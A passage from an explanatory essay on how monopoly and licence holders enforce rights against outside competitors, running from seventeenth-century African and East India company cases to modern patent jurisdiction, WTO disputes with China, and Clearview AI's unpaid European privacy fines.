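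Pettigrew and Van Cleve believe that the company changed its mind because of *Beake*, which showed that Holt's court would not uphold seizures through company courts. The two companies shared officials and shareholders, so each knew about the other's cases. This is plausible, but the timing doesn't quite fit. *Beake* reached the court in the spring of 1689, so the Royal African Company probably knew something about it when it asked for the special verdict. It may have hoped that Holt would treat an African case differently.

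Historians disagree about what *Nightingale* decided. Stump (1974), in *An Economic Consequence of 1688*, concluded that it ended the Crown's authority to enforce the monopolies it had granted. Steve Pincus later took a similar view. On this reading, the African monopoly legally ended in 1690, eight years before Parliament opened the trade.

Nobody knows exactly what Holt said. One printed report sets out a long argument against the company's powers, and Stump inferred that Holt had presented it himself. Pettigrew and Van Cleve think it was only what Nightingale's lawyer, Bartholomew Shower, would have said if the company had defended its position. They point out that Shower expressly said he was not challenging the charter itself. An unpublished report also describes the question for the judges as whether the charter was valid "for seizing [ships] and goods", which is much narrower than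 whether the monopoly was lawful.

The decision appears to have protected English merchants from seizures through company courts and left the rest of the charter in force. Nobody can be certain whether it also covered seizures through the admiralty.

Their reading is more convincing, because the company's behaviour also fits it. In March 1690, after an initial ruling against it in the case, the company told its colonial agents to stop making seizures under the charter but to continue customs seizures. It would have had little reason to keep enforcing its monopoly if everybody thought the monopoly had ended. But the company had lost its most frightening penalty, and its remaining tools depended heavily on government help.

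*Dockwray v Dickenson*, decided in about 1696, went further. The Royal African Company had seized William Dockwra's property, allegedly on the direct order of Charles II. Holt held that the king's order was illegal and that anyone who acted on an illegal royal order risked having to pay damages. A captain could no longer protect himself by obtaining a royal commission. The company was still fighting the case in 1704, when it printed its arguments for an appeal to the House of Lords.

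Pettigrew and Van Cleve use estimates from a database of slave voyages to argue that *Dockwray* encouraged interlopers more than *Nightingale* did. In one earlier year, the company assembled 21 cargoes for Africa, and the database lists no slaving voyages by interlopers. After merchants understood the decision, interlopers made 19 slaving voyages in a single year and the company made eight.

Some of this increase may be due to incomplete records, since the database is not comprehensive and interlopers had good reason to hide their voyages while the company could still seize their ships. England's war with France also ended in 1697, which made the sea safer. The ruling probably still contributed, because it removed one of the largest risks of the trade. The same judges who protected merchants' property abroad had agreed in 1689 that enslaved people were merchandise in international trade,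 so stronger rights for English merchants meant that more Africans were sold into slavery.

### The price of a licence

Both companies could also sell licences to outsiders. The king promised in the East India Company's charter not to license anyone without the company's consent. The Royal African Company sold licences to interlopers who agreed to respect its monopoly. Each sale brought in money and saved the cost of a pursuit, but it also gave the company a lawful competitor.

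The company charged a percentage premium for these licences. The premium was highest when royal support peaked, and had fallen by the time Parliament was debating the monopoly in the 1690s. K. G. Davies, who wrote the standard history of the company, saw the decline as a sign that the monopoly was ending. Pettigrew and Van Cleve reply that merchants were still paying, so they must have thought a licence was a better deal than breaking the monopoly.

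A merchant should pay for a licence only if it costs less than the penalty he expects without one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an interloper has a cargo worth £1,000 and a 30% chance of losing it to the company. If he is indifferent to risk, he should pay up to £300 for a licence. If judges hostile to the company reduce the chance of seizure to 10%, he should pay no more than £100. The company's monopoly is then much weaker, but it still has some value.

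The premium is useful evidence of the chance of seizure because it reflects the judgement of people who were risking their own money. Historians cannot observe that chance directly, and a count of seizures can mislead them because a company that deters all unlicensed merchants will have no ships to seize.

It is only a rough measure, however. Merchants will also pay less for a licence if the trade becomes less profitable or enemy warships make voyages more dangerous. A company short of money may cut its price to attract more buyers. The Royal African Company had weak finances and faced a long war with France, so the courts and Parliament probably did not cause the whole decline.

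### Why only one monopoly survived

By 1683 the East India Company and the Royal African Company had almost the same legal powers, and later court decisions weakened both. Yet only the East India Company kept its monopoly after 1698. Pettigrew and Van Cleve conclude that the explanation must lie outside the law, mainly in domestic politics and the companies' strength abroad.

William III needed money and supplies for his war against Louis XIV, and the East India Company could provide both. In the early 1690s his ministers told the company that all the judges considered its charter legally valid, but that the king wanted to know what the company had to offer. The two sides negotiated over the price and credit terms of saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder that the company imported. On the day its governor reported the news, the company began issuing new commissions to seize English interlopers.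 It continued this policy even after losing *Sands v Child*, and William's new charter did not reduce its enforcement powers.

The Royal African Company gave William shares worth £1,000 in January 1689, but he would not use his power to support its monopoly, and colonial governors rarely helped it either.

The East India Company's opponents were also easier to satisfy. England mainly sent silver and gold to India and brought back luxuries, some of which competed with English manufactures. Few people outside the trade thought they would benefit from opening it to everybody. The leading interlopers mostly wanted a share of the profits, and Parliament gave them a chance to buy one in 1698. Two East India companies then competed for some years until the government arranged their union in 1708.

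The campaign to open the African trade had many more supporters. English manufacturers sold woollens and other goods to West Africa. The colonial planters who sided with the interlopers had creditors in Britain who wanted the plantations to earn enough to repay them. Dozens of English towns and American colonies petitioned in support of the interlopers. The company's opponents also had the easier task in Parliament, because the company needed a statute to restore its monopoly and they only had to block it.

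The companies' positions overseas also differed. The East India Company strengthened its power by building fortified towns in India, where local merchants came for protection and the company could raise revenue. Madras grew from a few thousand inhabitants in the mid-seventeenth century to almost 100,000 in the early eighteenth. The Royal African Company's forts were largely a burden. It dealt with many small states on the West African coast, which had little reason to make a lasting alliance with one European buyer when many others were competing for their trade. Its main base at Cape Coast remained a town of a few thousand people.

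A comparison of two companies cannot show how much each of these factors mattered. The East India Company had more friends in government and more power abroad, and each advantage helped it gain the other. Pettigrew and Van Cleve describe this part of their argument as exploratory. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that either monopoly depended mainly on the wording of its charter.

Parliament settled the question of who could trade in Africa with the Trade to Africa Act of 1698. The act opened the trade to any English subject who paid a 10% duty on exports. Horrigan adds that goods imported from the northern part of the coast, between Cape Blanco and Cape Mount, also carried a 10% duty. In return for the duties, the company had to maintain its forts and supply them with soldiers and artillery.

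Pettigrew and Van Cleve call this a compulsory licensing scheme. The company could no longer refuse a competitor or set the price, because Parliament had fixed it. In principle the duty solved a free-rider problem, because every merchant on the coast now helped pay for the forts. Horrigan argues that the Act was mainly meant to strengthen the English colonial presence in West Africa, which its supporters considered essential to trade and empire.

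The independent merchants soon overtook the company. Even in 1703–4, when their trade was lowest, they made more than twice as many voyages as the company. Horrigan finds that the company's own trade also grew briefly after the Act, and that the company and its supposed rivals often cooperated. When the Act expired in 1712, British merchants could carry on the slave trade without paying the duty. An open market supplied the plantations with far more enslaved people than the monopoly had.

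### Rivals with their own charters

The English cases were disputes between subjects of the same king. Even when both companies came from the same country, a competitor with its own charter or permission could claim that it was licensed too, which made lawsuits harder to win.

The Dutch East India Company (VOC) received its monopoly in 1602 from the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces. *Courting conflict* (Ekama, 2018) describes the company's long struggle with Isaac Le Maire, a former director. Le Maire founded a rival, the Australia Company, which discovered a new route to Asia around Cape Horn in 1616. The VOC's charter covered voyages through the Strait of Magellan or around the Cape of Good Hope, so Le Maire could argue that his ships had not violated it.

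The VOC had a similar problem with the Magellan Company, which had received its own charter in the 1590s. The VOC's founding charter allowed it to continue. The States General tried to manage both disputes by agreeing terms with the companies, and the cases went to court only when those arrangements collapsed. By the 1630s the VOC had eliminated its Dutch competitors.

A little over a century after the Australia Company's voyage, the VOC accused Jacob Roggeveen, an employee of the Dutch West India Company, of breaking its monopoly in much the same way. The VOC studied the Australia Company case and chose to keep the new dispute out of court, which suggests that the earlier case had not gone well. The States General settled the matter instead.

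The Dutch West India Company (WIC) held the Dutch monopoly on trade with West Africa, and it more often let competitors in under contract. One of them was a company from Courland, a duchy on the Baltic coast in what is now Latvia. Dutch courts could rule on the contract, and a dispute between the WIC and Courland's agent, Henry Momber, reached the High Court. But Courland had a foreign ruler, and Ekama finds that diplomacy was a significant part of managing these conflicts. In some cases the States General overruled the Dutch admiralty's jurisdiction for reasons of state.

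In 1695 England faced a competitor when the Scottish Parliament chartered the Company of Scotland to trade with Africa, Asia and the Americas. England and Scotland shared a king but had separate laws, so English courts could not cancel the charter. Instead, the English Parliament frightened away investors in London, and an English diplomat discouraged merchants in Hamburg from investing. When the company founded a colony at Darien, in Panama, the governors of England's American colonies forbade people to supply it.

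The colony had failed by 1700, although disease and Spanish attacks caused much of the failure. The company survived until 1707, when the terms of the union between England and Scotland dissolved it and compensated its shareholders.

In 1722 the Holy Roman Emperor, Charles VI, chartered the Ostend Company to trade with Asia from the Austrian Netherlands, in what is now Belgium. The British and the Dutch saw it as a threat to their own East India companies. They could punish their own subjects for investing in it or serving on its ships, but their courts could not revoke the emperor's charter.

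Charles, however, had no son, and he needed other governments to accept his daughter Maria Theresa as his heir. He suspended the company in 1727, and in the Treaty of Vienna of 1731 he agreed to end its Asian trade permanently in return for a British guarantee of her inheritance.

The British removed a competitor that no English court could have closed, but in return they made a promise that helped draw them into a European war in the 1740s. The treaty bound only the emperor, but other rulers could still grant charters. In 1731 Colin Campbell, a Scottish merchant who had worked for the Ostend Company, helped found the Swedish East India Company with a charter from the king of Sweden.

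## Which court can hear the case, and under whose law

The Ostend Company's charter was valid in the Austrian Netherlands regardless of what English judges thought of it. Likewise, a patent gives its owner rights only in the country it covers, so an inventor who wants protection in ten countries needs ten patents. If the inventor of the folding pushchair has patents only in Britain and Germany, anyone may make and sell the same pushchair in Brazil.

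An owner who wants to stop a foreign competitor needs a law that covers what the competitor did and a court with power over the competitor. The two can come from different countries. For example, a Swedish court can hear a claim that a company infringed a Turkish patent, but it has to decide the infringement under Turkish law.

### Which licensees can sue

In Britain, an exclusive licensee that sues in its own name has to make the patent owner a party to the case. In American courts, a licensee that has received all the substantial rights in the patent, including the right to sue others, can sue alone, while an exclusive licensee with fewer rights normally has to bring the owner into the case. In the Unified Patent Court (UPC), which most EU countries share, an exclusive licensee can sue after giving the owner notice, unless the licence says otherwise. A non-exclusive licensee usually cannot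 sue in any of these systems, because it has permission to use the invention but no right to keep others out.

Exclusive licences often cover only one country. If a competitor sells in ten countries and a different company holds the exclusive licence in each, each licensee can sue only over sales in its own country. The rights owner may be the only one with a claim in all ten, and it has little reason to sue if its licensees paid a fixed sum in advance.

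### When American law applies abroad

American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States. This presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for interpreting statutes, so Congress can still regulate conduct abroad if it makes its intention clear enough.

The modern version of the rule comes from *RJR Nabisco v European Community*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2016. The European Community had sued an American tobacco company for allegedly laundering drug money through cigarette purchases, which it said had harmed state-owned cigarette businesses in Europe. It relied on RICO, a statute against organised crime. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) sets out the two steps that the Court laid down:

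1. The court looks for a clear indication that Congress meant the provision to apply abroad. If it finds one, the provision applies as far as Congress intended.
2. If it finds none, the court identifies the provision's "focus", meaning what Congress was trying to regulate or protect. The claim can go ahead only if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

The Court held that RICO's criminal provisions apply abroad whenever the underlying crime does. The money-laundering statute expressly covers Americans acting abroad, so RICO does too. But by four votes to three, the Court held that a private claimant must show an injury to its business or property in the United States. A prosecutor can therefore use RICO against some foreign conduct that the companies it harmed cannot sue over. If a legislature wants private licence holders to enforce a licensing regime against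 foreign conduct, it has to make clear that both the prohibition and their right to sue apply abroad.

The U.S. Supreme Court made the second step stricter in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), a trade mark dispute. Hetronic, an American company, makes remote controls for construction equipment. Abitron, once its licensed distributor, claimed to own much of Hetronic's intellectual property and started putting Hetronic's marks on its own products. A jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million for sales around the world, and the trial judge banned Abitron from using the marks anywhere. An appeals court narrowed the ban but kept the damages.

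All nine Justices agreed that the appeal court had gone too far. Five held that the trade mark provisions cover only infringing use of a mark in American commerce. The other four would have applied them to foreign conduct likely to confuse buyers in the United States. The blog's author, who filed a brief supporting the minority's position, objects that a rule based on where conduct occurs can exclude cases Congress wanted to cover, particularly if Congress was trying to prevent harmful effects at home.

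The objection has some force. A foreign manufacturer can now mark its goods abroad and leave the importing to somebody else. The trade mark owner can still sue the importer, but the importer may be a small company with few assets. On the other hand, a worldwide ban from an Oklahoma court would have applied in countries where Abitron might have had a good claim to the marks.

### Exported parts and foreign copies

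A similar problem had already come up in American patent law, over a shrimp-cleaning machine. Deepsouth could not sell the machine in the United States because a competitor, Laitram, held the patent. Deepsouth instead made the parts in the United States and shipped them in three boxes to foreign buyers, who could assemble the machine in less than an hour. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that this was legal because nobody had made the complete machine in the United States.

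Congress responded in 1984 with section 271(f) of the Patent Act. A company now infringes if it supplies all or a substantial portion of an invention's components from the United States and actively induces someone to combine them abroad. It also infringes if it knowingly exports a single component especially made for the invention and intends someone to assemble the invention there.

In *Microsoft Corp. v. AT&T Corp.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how this applied to software. AT&T held a patent on a computer that could encode and compress recorded speech, and installing Windows gave any computer that ability. Microsoft sent foreign manufacturers a master copy of Windows on a disk or by encrypted transmission. The manufacturers copied it and installed the copies on computers they made and sold abroad.

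Microsoft accepted that it had infringed when it installed Windows on its own computers in the United States. But the master copy it sent abroad was never itself installed on the foreign computers. The Court held that only a physical copy of the software could be a "component", and that the manufacturers had made those copies abroad. An appeal court had reasoned that copying software is so quick and cheap that sending a master amounts to supplying the copies. The Court replied that keys are also easy to copy from a master, and that the statute had no test for when copying is easy enough to count as supply. It conceded that its ruling might leave a loophole, but left it to Congress to close. In the meantime, AT&T could obtain and enforce patents in the countries concerned.

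A rule about exports is much weaker when the export is information. Deepsouth had to send three more boxes for every machine it sold, so a law against exporting parts could stop its whole foreign business, but Microsoft could supply any number of computers from a single disk.

WesternGeco, which surveys the ocean floor for oil companies, fared better because its competitor, ION, had shipped hardware. ION made components in the United States and sent them to customers abroad, who assembled them into a system indistinguishable from WesternGeco's and used it to compete for survey work. A jury awarded WesternGeco $12.5 million in royalties and $93.4 million in lost profits. The courts rejected ION's argument that WesternGeco had no right to sue because it did not own the patents, but initially accepted its argument that American law could not compensate WesternGeco for profits lost abroad.

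In *WesternGeco LLC v. ION Geophysical Corp* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that a patent owner could recover lost foreign profits. The Court skipped the first step of its extraterritoriality test and decided the case on the second, which is whether the case involves a domestic application of the statute. It reasoned that the infringement was exporting the components from the United States, and that the foreign events were merely incidental to it.

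Whether a patent owner can recover lost profits or only a reasonable royalty matters a great deal for deterrence. A reasonable royalty is roughly what a lawful user would have paid for a licence, so an infringer that can lose no more than that has little financial reason to buy a licence before it is caught. Lost profits raised ION's liability from $12.5 million to $105.9 million, but they were available only because ION had exported parts from the United States. A competitor that designs, makes and sells everything abroad does not infringe an American patent.

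### Power over a foreign company

Even if American law covers the conduct, the court needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant. Constitutional due process normally requires a foreign company to have "minimum contacts" with the place where it is sued. Regular sales there are often enough if the dispute is about those sales.

Until 1993, a foreign company could escape the courts of every state if its dealings with the United States were substantial overall but too few in any one state. Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure closed this loophole for claims under federal law, such as patent claims. The rule, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Says Gilstrap's Grant of CA Transfer to Chinese Company* (2023), lets a federal court hear such a case if the defendant is not subject to jurisdiction in any state's courts of general jurisdiction and hearing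 the case is consistent with the Constitution. In practice, the court can then count the company's contacts with the whole country.

After Stingray sued TP-Link, a Chinese company, for patent infringement in Texas, TP-Link argued that the Texas court had no power over it and that Rule 4(k)(2) did not apply because it would agree to a case in California. The Federal Circuit held in *In Re Stingray IP Solutions, LLC* (2023) that a defendant cannot defeat the rule by consenting to another state's courts after the claimant has sued. TP-Link could still try to show that Stingray could have sued in California in the first place.

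Congress may be able to go further. In *Fuld v PLO* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that gave federal courts jurisdiction over the Palestine Liberation Organization in a suit by American victims of terrorist attacks and their families. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Decides Fuld v. PLO*, the Court reasoned that the federal government's wider authority allows "a more flexible jurisdictional inquiry" than the one for state courts. The statute was valid because it covered conduct with a meaningful relationship to the United States and reflected a considered judgement about foreign policy.

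The Court did not say how far this authority extends, and Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules On Fifth Amendment Due Process Analysis* (2025) describes the decision as covering only cases where a federal statute authorises jurisdiction. Still, the decision offers a possible model for a licensing law in which Congress could specify which foreign conduct brings an unlicensed competitor before American courts, instead of leaving judges to assess the competitor's contacts with the United States. A foreign company with no connection to the United States would probably remain outside the courts' jurisdiction.

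### Suing a company in its home state

In Europe, jurisdiction depends more on where the defendant is based. Under the Brussels I bis Regulation, which covers civil and commercial cases, a claimant can normally sue a company in the EU country where it is domiciled, even over harm elsewhere. But only the courts of the country that granted a patent can decide whether it is valid. Defendants in patent cases very often argue that the patent is invalid, so this exception could have kept most cases over foreign patents out of the defendant's home courts.

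BSH, a German manufacturer, held a European patent on vacuum cleaner technology. An applicant for a European patent files one application and then validates the granted patent in each country, which produces a bundle of national patents. BSH had validated its patent in ten countries, including Sweden, Britain and Türkiye. In 2020 it sued its Swedish competitor Electrolux in Sweden for infringing all ten national patents. Electrolux argued that the foreign patents were invalid and that a Swedish court therefore could not hear the claims based on them. The Swedish trial court agreed that it had no jurisdiction over those claims.

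The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed in *BSH Hausgeräte v Electrolux* (2025). It held that the court of the defendant's home state can decide whether the defendant has infringed a foreign patent, even if the defendant disputes its validity. What happens to the validity argument depends on where the patent comes from:

- If another EU country granted the patent, only that country's courts can decide whether it is valid. The home court can pause the infringement case if there is a reasonable chance that they will cancel the patent.
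- If a country outside the EU granted it, the home court can generally decide the validity argument itself, but its decision binds only the two parties.

So if the Swedish court finds the Turkish patent invalid, Electrolux wins the Turkish part of the case, but the patent stays on the Turkish register and other companies still have to respect it. EAPIL's *BSH Hausgeräte* (2025) connects this limit to the principle that one state's courts should not interfere with another state's grant of a patent, which is an act of sovereignty. AIPPI's *Court of Justice of the EU Rules on Jurisdiction* adds that treaties with the other country, or a lawsuit already under way there, can change this.

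The savings can be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that an infringer costs a patent owner €5 million in each of two big countries and €500,000 in each of eight small ones. If every lawsuit costs €1 million, the owner will sue only in the two big countries and gain €8 million after costs. If a single lawsuit covering all ten countries costs €2 million, the owner recovers €14 million and keeps €12 million, and the infringer can no longer infringe in the eight small countries without being sued.

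Patent lawyers have argued for decades about whether courts should hear cases involving foreign patents. Hoyng (2025), in *CJEU*, recalls that most of them once thought courts should not, which he says is still the law in the United States. Dutch judges began granting cross-border injunctions anyway, which some British lawyers called "cowboy justice". Gowling WLG's *EU courts can overreach in foreign patent disputes* warns that the 2025 ruling will encourage claimants to shop for a favourable court and defendants to seek foreign orders blocking the lawsuit.

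The ruling has two more basic limitations for licensing regimes. It covers only civil and commercial cases, so a regulator cannot use it to collect a fine or enforce a public permit abroad. The claimant also has to sue where the defendant is domiciled. That is convenient against Electrolux, a well-known company in a country with reliable courts, but an unlicensed competitor can choose a home state where enforcement is difficult.

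### How far the Unified Patent Court has gone

The UPC quickly adopted the Court of Justice's approach. In *Fujifilm v Kodak*, its Mannheim division heard a claim that Kodak companies domiciled in Germany had infringed the British part of a European patent, although Britain belongs to neither the EU nor the UPC. A&O Shearman's *The Unified Patent Court Grants “Long-Arm” Injunction Covering the UK* reports that the division upheld the British patent as between the parties and banned the companies from infringing it in Britain.

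The UPC's Court of Appeal overturned the injunction on 2 June 2026. Bristows' *Rapid reaction* explains that the court did not do so for lack of jurisdiction, and that it confirmed the UPC can hear claims about patents outside its own territory. Morgan Lewis' *UPC Court of Appeal Clarifies Jurisdiction Over Non-UPC Patents* (2026) adds that the court distinguished between accepting jurisdiction and exercising it. Judges exercising it must apply the relevant national law and take account of comity between states, which lets them hold back from a ruling that would intrude too far on another country's courts.

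The Court of Appeal has been stricter about defendants based elsewhere. KEEEX, a French company, sued Adobe, OpenAI and others in the Paris division, which thought it could hear claims about infringement in other countries because some of the damage had occurred in UPC territory. Mondaq's *UPC Court of Appeal identifies limits to long arm jurisdiction* reports that the Court of Appeal rejected this on 13 March 2026. Damage inside the territory lets the UPC deal with that damage, but not with claims about patents elsewhere. Pinsent Masons explains that for those claims, the defendant must be based in a UPC country or closely connected to an "anchor defendant" that is.

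It is not yet clear who can serve as an anchor. The UPC has asked the Court of Justice about a seller based outside the EU whose products were on sale in Spain, an EU country that has not joined the UPC. The possible anchor is a service provider in UPC territory, which the seller needed under EU product safety rules to sell its product in the EU (Coe, 2026, *UPC Court of Appeal imposes clear limit on long arm jurisdiction*). Freshfields' *Is the sky the limit?* (July 2026) still listed questions from this referral as open.

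If the Court of Justice accepts the service provider as an anchor defendant, a rule written for product safety will also give a patent court jurisdiction over foreign sellers. A licensing authority could deliberately create a similar basis for jurisdiction by requiring every foreign supplier to appoint a local representative. Law-abiding companies would comply, and those that refused would at least be easier to identify as unlicensed.

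### Worldwide royalties

British courts can influence a company's business worldwide without ruling on foreign patents. Their approach depends on standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to meet an industry standard such as 5G, so a phone maker cannot design around them. In return for having its technology in the standard, the patent owner promises to license the patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

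Unwired Planet, which owned patents of this kind, sued the Chinese company Huawei in London for infringing its British patents. The companies disagreed about the terms of a fair licence. The English courts decided that two sensible companies would agree on a single worldwide licence, because nobody would want to negotiate country by country. The courts set the terms and told Huawei to accept them or stop selling the infringing products in Britain. The UK Supreme Court upheld this approach in 2020.

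The ban applied only in Britain, so its influence abroad depends on how much a company values the British market. A phone maker that earns £20 million a year in Britain should sign a worldwide licence if it costs an extra £15 million a year, but would be better off leaving Britain if the licence cost an extra £30 million.

ip fray's *The EU has apparently LOST the WTO proceedings against China* says that German and British courts were pushing companies into global licences before any Chinese court claimed the power to set global terms. Chinese courts now also set worldwide royalties in disputes with a sufficient connection to China. Many of the world's phone makers are Chinese and expect lower royalties from courts there. Each side in a dispute therefore has a reason to file first in the court it prefers and to stop the other side from suing elsewhere.

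### How two courts can give opposite orders

An anti-suit injunction is an order not to start or continue a lawsuit in another country. It is addressed to the litigant, so the court does not have to claim power over the foreign judges. English and American courts have long issued such orders.

China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU's Loss Regarding China's Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025) reports that in August 2020 China's Supreme People's Court held that Chinese courts could issue anti-suit injunctions against patent owners and fine those who disobeyed 1 million yuan a day. According to NCCU, a university in Taiwan, Huawei was in a royalty dispute with Conversant, a patent owner. The court ordered Conversant not to sue Huawei in Germany, or enforce a German judgment against it, until the Chinese case was over.

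The European Commission puts such fines at more than €130,000 a day, according to Lewis Silkin's *WTO rules in favour of China in EU patent enforcement complaint* (2025). That is about €47 million a year. A patent owner with assets in China would need to expect more than that from its German judgment for enforcement to be worthwhile.

Conversant could still obey both countries' courts. A German judgment allows the winner to enforce it but does not compel it to, so Conversant only had to wait. A direct contradiction arises when both courts require something of the same company. An exclusive licence can produce one, as in this invented example:

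1. A technology company holds patents in China and Germany. It gives a German manufacturer an exclusive licence for Germany and promises not to license anyone else there.
2. A Chinese manufacturer asks a Chinese court to set the terms of a worldwide licence. The court sets them and orders the technology company to grant the licence, which includes Germany.
3. The German manufacturer asks a German court to protect its exclusive rights. The court orders the technology company not to license anyone else in Germany.
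4. The technology company must now license the Chinese manufacturer in Germany, and must not.

Whatever the company does, it disobeys one of the courts. It will probably obey the one that can do it more harm, which depends on where it keeps its money and earns its income. Both courts may be acting reasonably. The German court is enforcing a contract about a German patent, and the Chinese court is trying to settle a worldwide dispute in a single case. Either could avoid the conflict by leaving the German part of the dispute to the other, but no higher court can make them do so.

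### The EU's cases against China

With no common court available, the EU took China to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In its first case, DS611, which began in February 2022, the EU argued that China's anti-suit injunctions violated TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. In April 2025 a panel found that China did have an anti-suit injunction policy but rejected most of the EU's claims.

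The EU appealed to arbitrators, who largely reversed the panel on 21 July 2025. TRIPS requires each member to give patent owners certain exclusive rights, and the panel had accepted China's argument that its duties did not extend to other members' patents. The arbitrators answered that members must "not frustrate the patent owner's ability" to use rights another member has granted, as quoted in China IPR's *The WTO's Arbitral Decision on Chinese SEP Practices in DS 611* (2025). They were also concerned that the injunctions interfered with owners' freedom to agree licences in other countries.

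South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) criticises the award as a significant departure from earlier readings of TRIPS and a threat to national autonomy. The criticism points to a real problem, since the new duty has no obvious limit. Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* suggests that the award may also stop German, British and American courts from issuing similar injunctions.

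The award's practical effect is harder to judge. ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy to the extent that it ever existed* reports that during the dispute China dropped the policy, if there was one, and that the EU is still monitoring it. If the losing government does not comply, the WTO can only authorise the winner to retaliate, usually with tariffs. It cannot cancel a court order or compensate a company.

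The second case, DS632, concerns the worldwide royalties themselves. The EU objects that Chinese courts set binding terms, without both parties' consent, for portfolios that include European patents. It says this interferes with its own courts. China blocked the first request for a panel, as The Express Tribune's *WTO to examine EU complaint over China high-tech patents* reports, but WTO rules make approval of a second request practically automatic. Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* dates the panel's establishment to 19 March 2026.

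The EU's position is somewhat awkward because its own courts now rule on foreign patents. Its best defence is that *BSH* lets a court decide whether a company from its own country has infringed particular patents under the law of the countries that granted them, whereas a worldwide royalty puts a price on a whole portfolio, including patents that no court has examined. But the licence in *Unwired Planet* does this too. If the EU wins, the British practice will also be difficult to defend, although a British court formally lets the defendant choose between accepting the licence and giving up the British market.

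The four systems compare as follows in patent cases:

| System | Connection required | What a court can order | Where the order is meant to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Infringement in the United States or export of components from it, and a defendant with enough contacts there | Damages and a ban on further infringement | The United States, though damages can include profits lost abroad |
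| European Union | A defendant domiciled in the court's territory; the UPC also accepts a close connection to an anchor defendant there | Damages and a ban on infringing domestic and foreign patents | Every country whose patent is part of the claim, but rulings on the validity of non-EU patents bind only the parties |
| United Kingdom | Infringement of a British patent | A ban on sales unless the defendant accepts a FRAND licence | Britain for the ban, the whole world for the licence |
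| China | A sufficient connection to China, such as Chinese patents in the disputed portfolio | Royalty terms and, under the policy at issue in DS611, a ban on foreign lawsuits with daily fines | The whole world |

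## When the competitor's home state does not cooperate

A regulator that fines a foreign competitor usually cannot get a court in the competitor's home state to collect the fine, because courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penal, revenue and public laws. Private claimants have more options, and a patent owner who wins damages in London can often ask a foreign court to collect them. The regulator instead needs help from the home state's government, which may collect taxes and licence fees from the competitor and think the competitor has done nothing wrong.

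### Why courts do not collect foreign fines

The leading English case, *Government of India v Taylor*, is about tax. The Delhi Electric Supply & Traction Company was a British company that operated in India. According to Quimbee's *Government of India, Ministry of Finance (Revenue Division) v. Taylor*, it sold its electricity and tramway business in 1947 and moved most of the proceeds to England. When the company went into liquidation, the Indian government claimed tax on the sale. Although the money was in England, the House of Lords rejected the claim in January 1955 because English courts generally do not enforce foreign tax laws, directly or indirectly.

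Lord Keith, one of the judges, discussed two explanations for the rule. One is that a tax claim extends the sovereign power that imposed the tax, so enforcing it would let one state exercise its authority inside another. The other, which he took from the American judge Learned Hand, is that courts should not pass judgement on another state's arrangements for its own public order. Both explanations also apply to a regulator's fine.

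A government can't avoid the rule by having somebody else bring the claim. A few years before *Taylor*, the Irish courts refused to let the liquidator of a Scottish whisky company recover money that its director had taken to Ireland, because the whole purpose of the lawsuit was to pay the British tax authorities.

American courts have a similar rule. In *Huntington v Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court held that a law is penal in this sense if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public rather than to compensate an injured person. In most American states, statutes on foreign money judgments also exclude fines and penalties. If a British court confirmed Ofcom's fine against 4chan as a debt, an American court would probably still treat it as a fine.

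Treaties have mostly kept the distinction between civil or commercial matters and administrative ones. The Hague Conference on Private International Law's *Convention of 2 July 2019 on the Recognition and Enforcement* (2019) makes civil and commercial judgments easier to enforce abroad. Article 1 excludes "revenue, customs or administrative matters", and Article 2 excludes privacy, intellectual property and law enforcement activities. A privacy regulator therefore cannot use the convention to collect a fine, and a patent licensee cannot use it to collect damages, although national law may still help the licensee.

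Governments can agree to collect debts owed to each other. EU countries, for example, do this for taxes and some fines under EU legislation. But a regulator can't make such an agreement on its own when a foreign company refuses to pay, and a home state has little reason to sign one if its companies would be the main targets.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, is the closest test so far of a country fining an AI company that has no presence there. Its software collects photographs of faces from public websites and converts each face into a set of numbers. A client who uploads a photograph gets back the pictures with the most similar numbers, with information about each. The database held tens of billions of faces by the time of the Upper Tribunal's decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International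 intervening)* (2025).

In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, and Britain's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million. France imposed a further fine in 2023, and the Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. PPC Land (2025) puts the European total at about €100 million. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that Clearview has not paid. The company appealed only in Britain.

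DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the Dutch authority admitted it did not expect Clearview to pay its €30.5 million fine either, though a spokesman called this "unacceptable". The authority also issued four orders to end the violations, with penalties of up to €5.1 million if Clearview disobeyed. These penalties are unlikely to sway a company that ignores a much larger fine.

EU privacy law also requires foreign companies like Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU. The Austrian authority ordered Clearview to do so in May 2023, according to *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) from the EDPB, the body that coordinates European privacy regulators. The EDPB lists the missing representative among the violations in the later Dutch decision. This duty has the same weakness as a fine, because the regulator has to enforce it against a company it can't reach.

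The European regulators easily detected Clearview, and their laws covered what it did, but they had almost no chance of collecting a fine. The threat of losing European customers was no use either. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024) quotes the company as saying that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that EU privacy law did not apply to it.

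In Britain, Clearview challenged the Commissioner's jurisdiction. It won in October 2023, when the First-tier Tribunal held that its work for foreign police and security agencies was outside the scope of British privacy law. The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025, for three main reasons:

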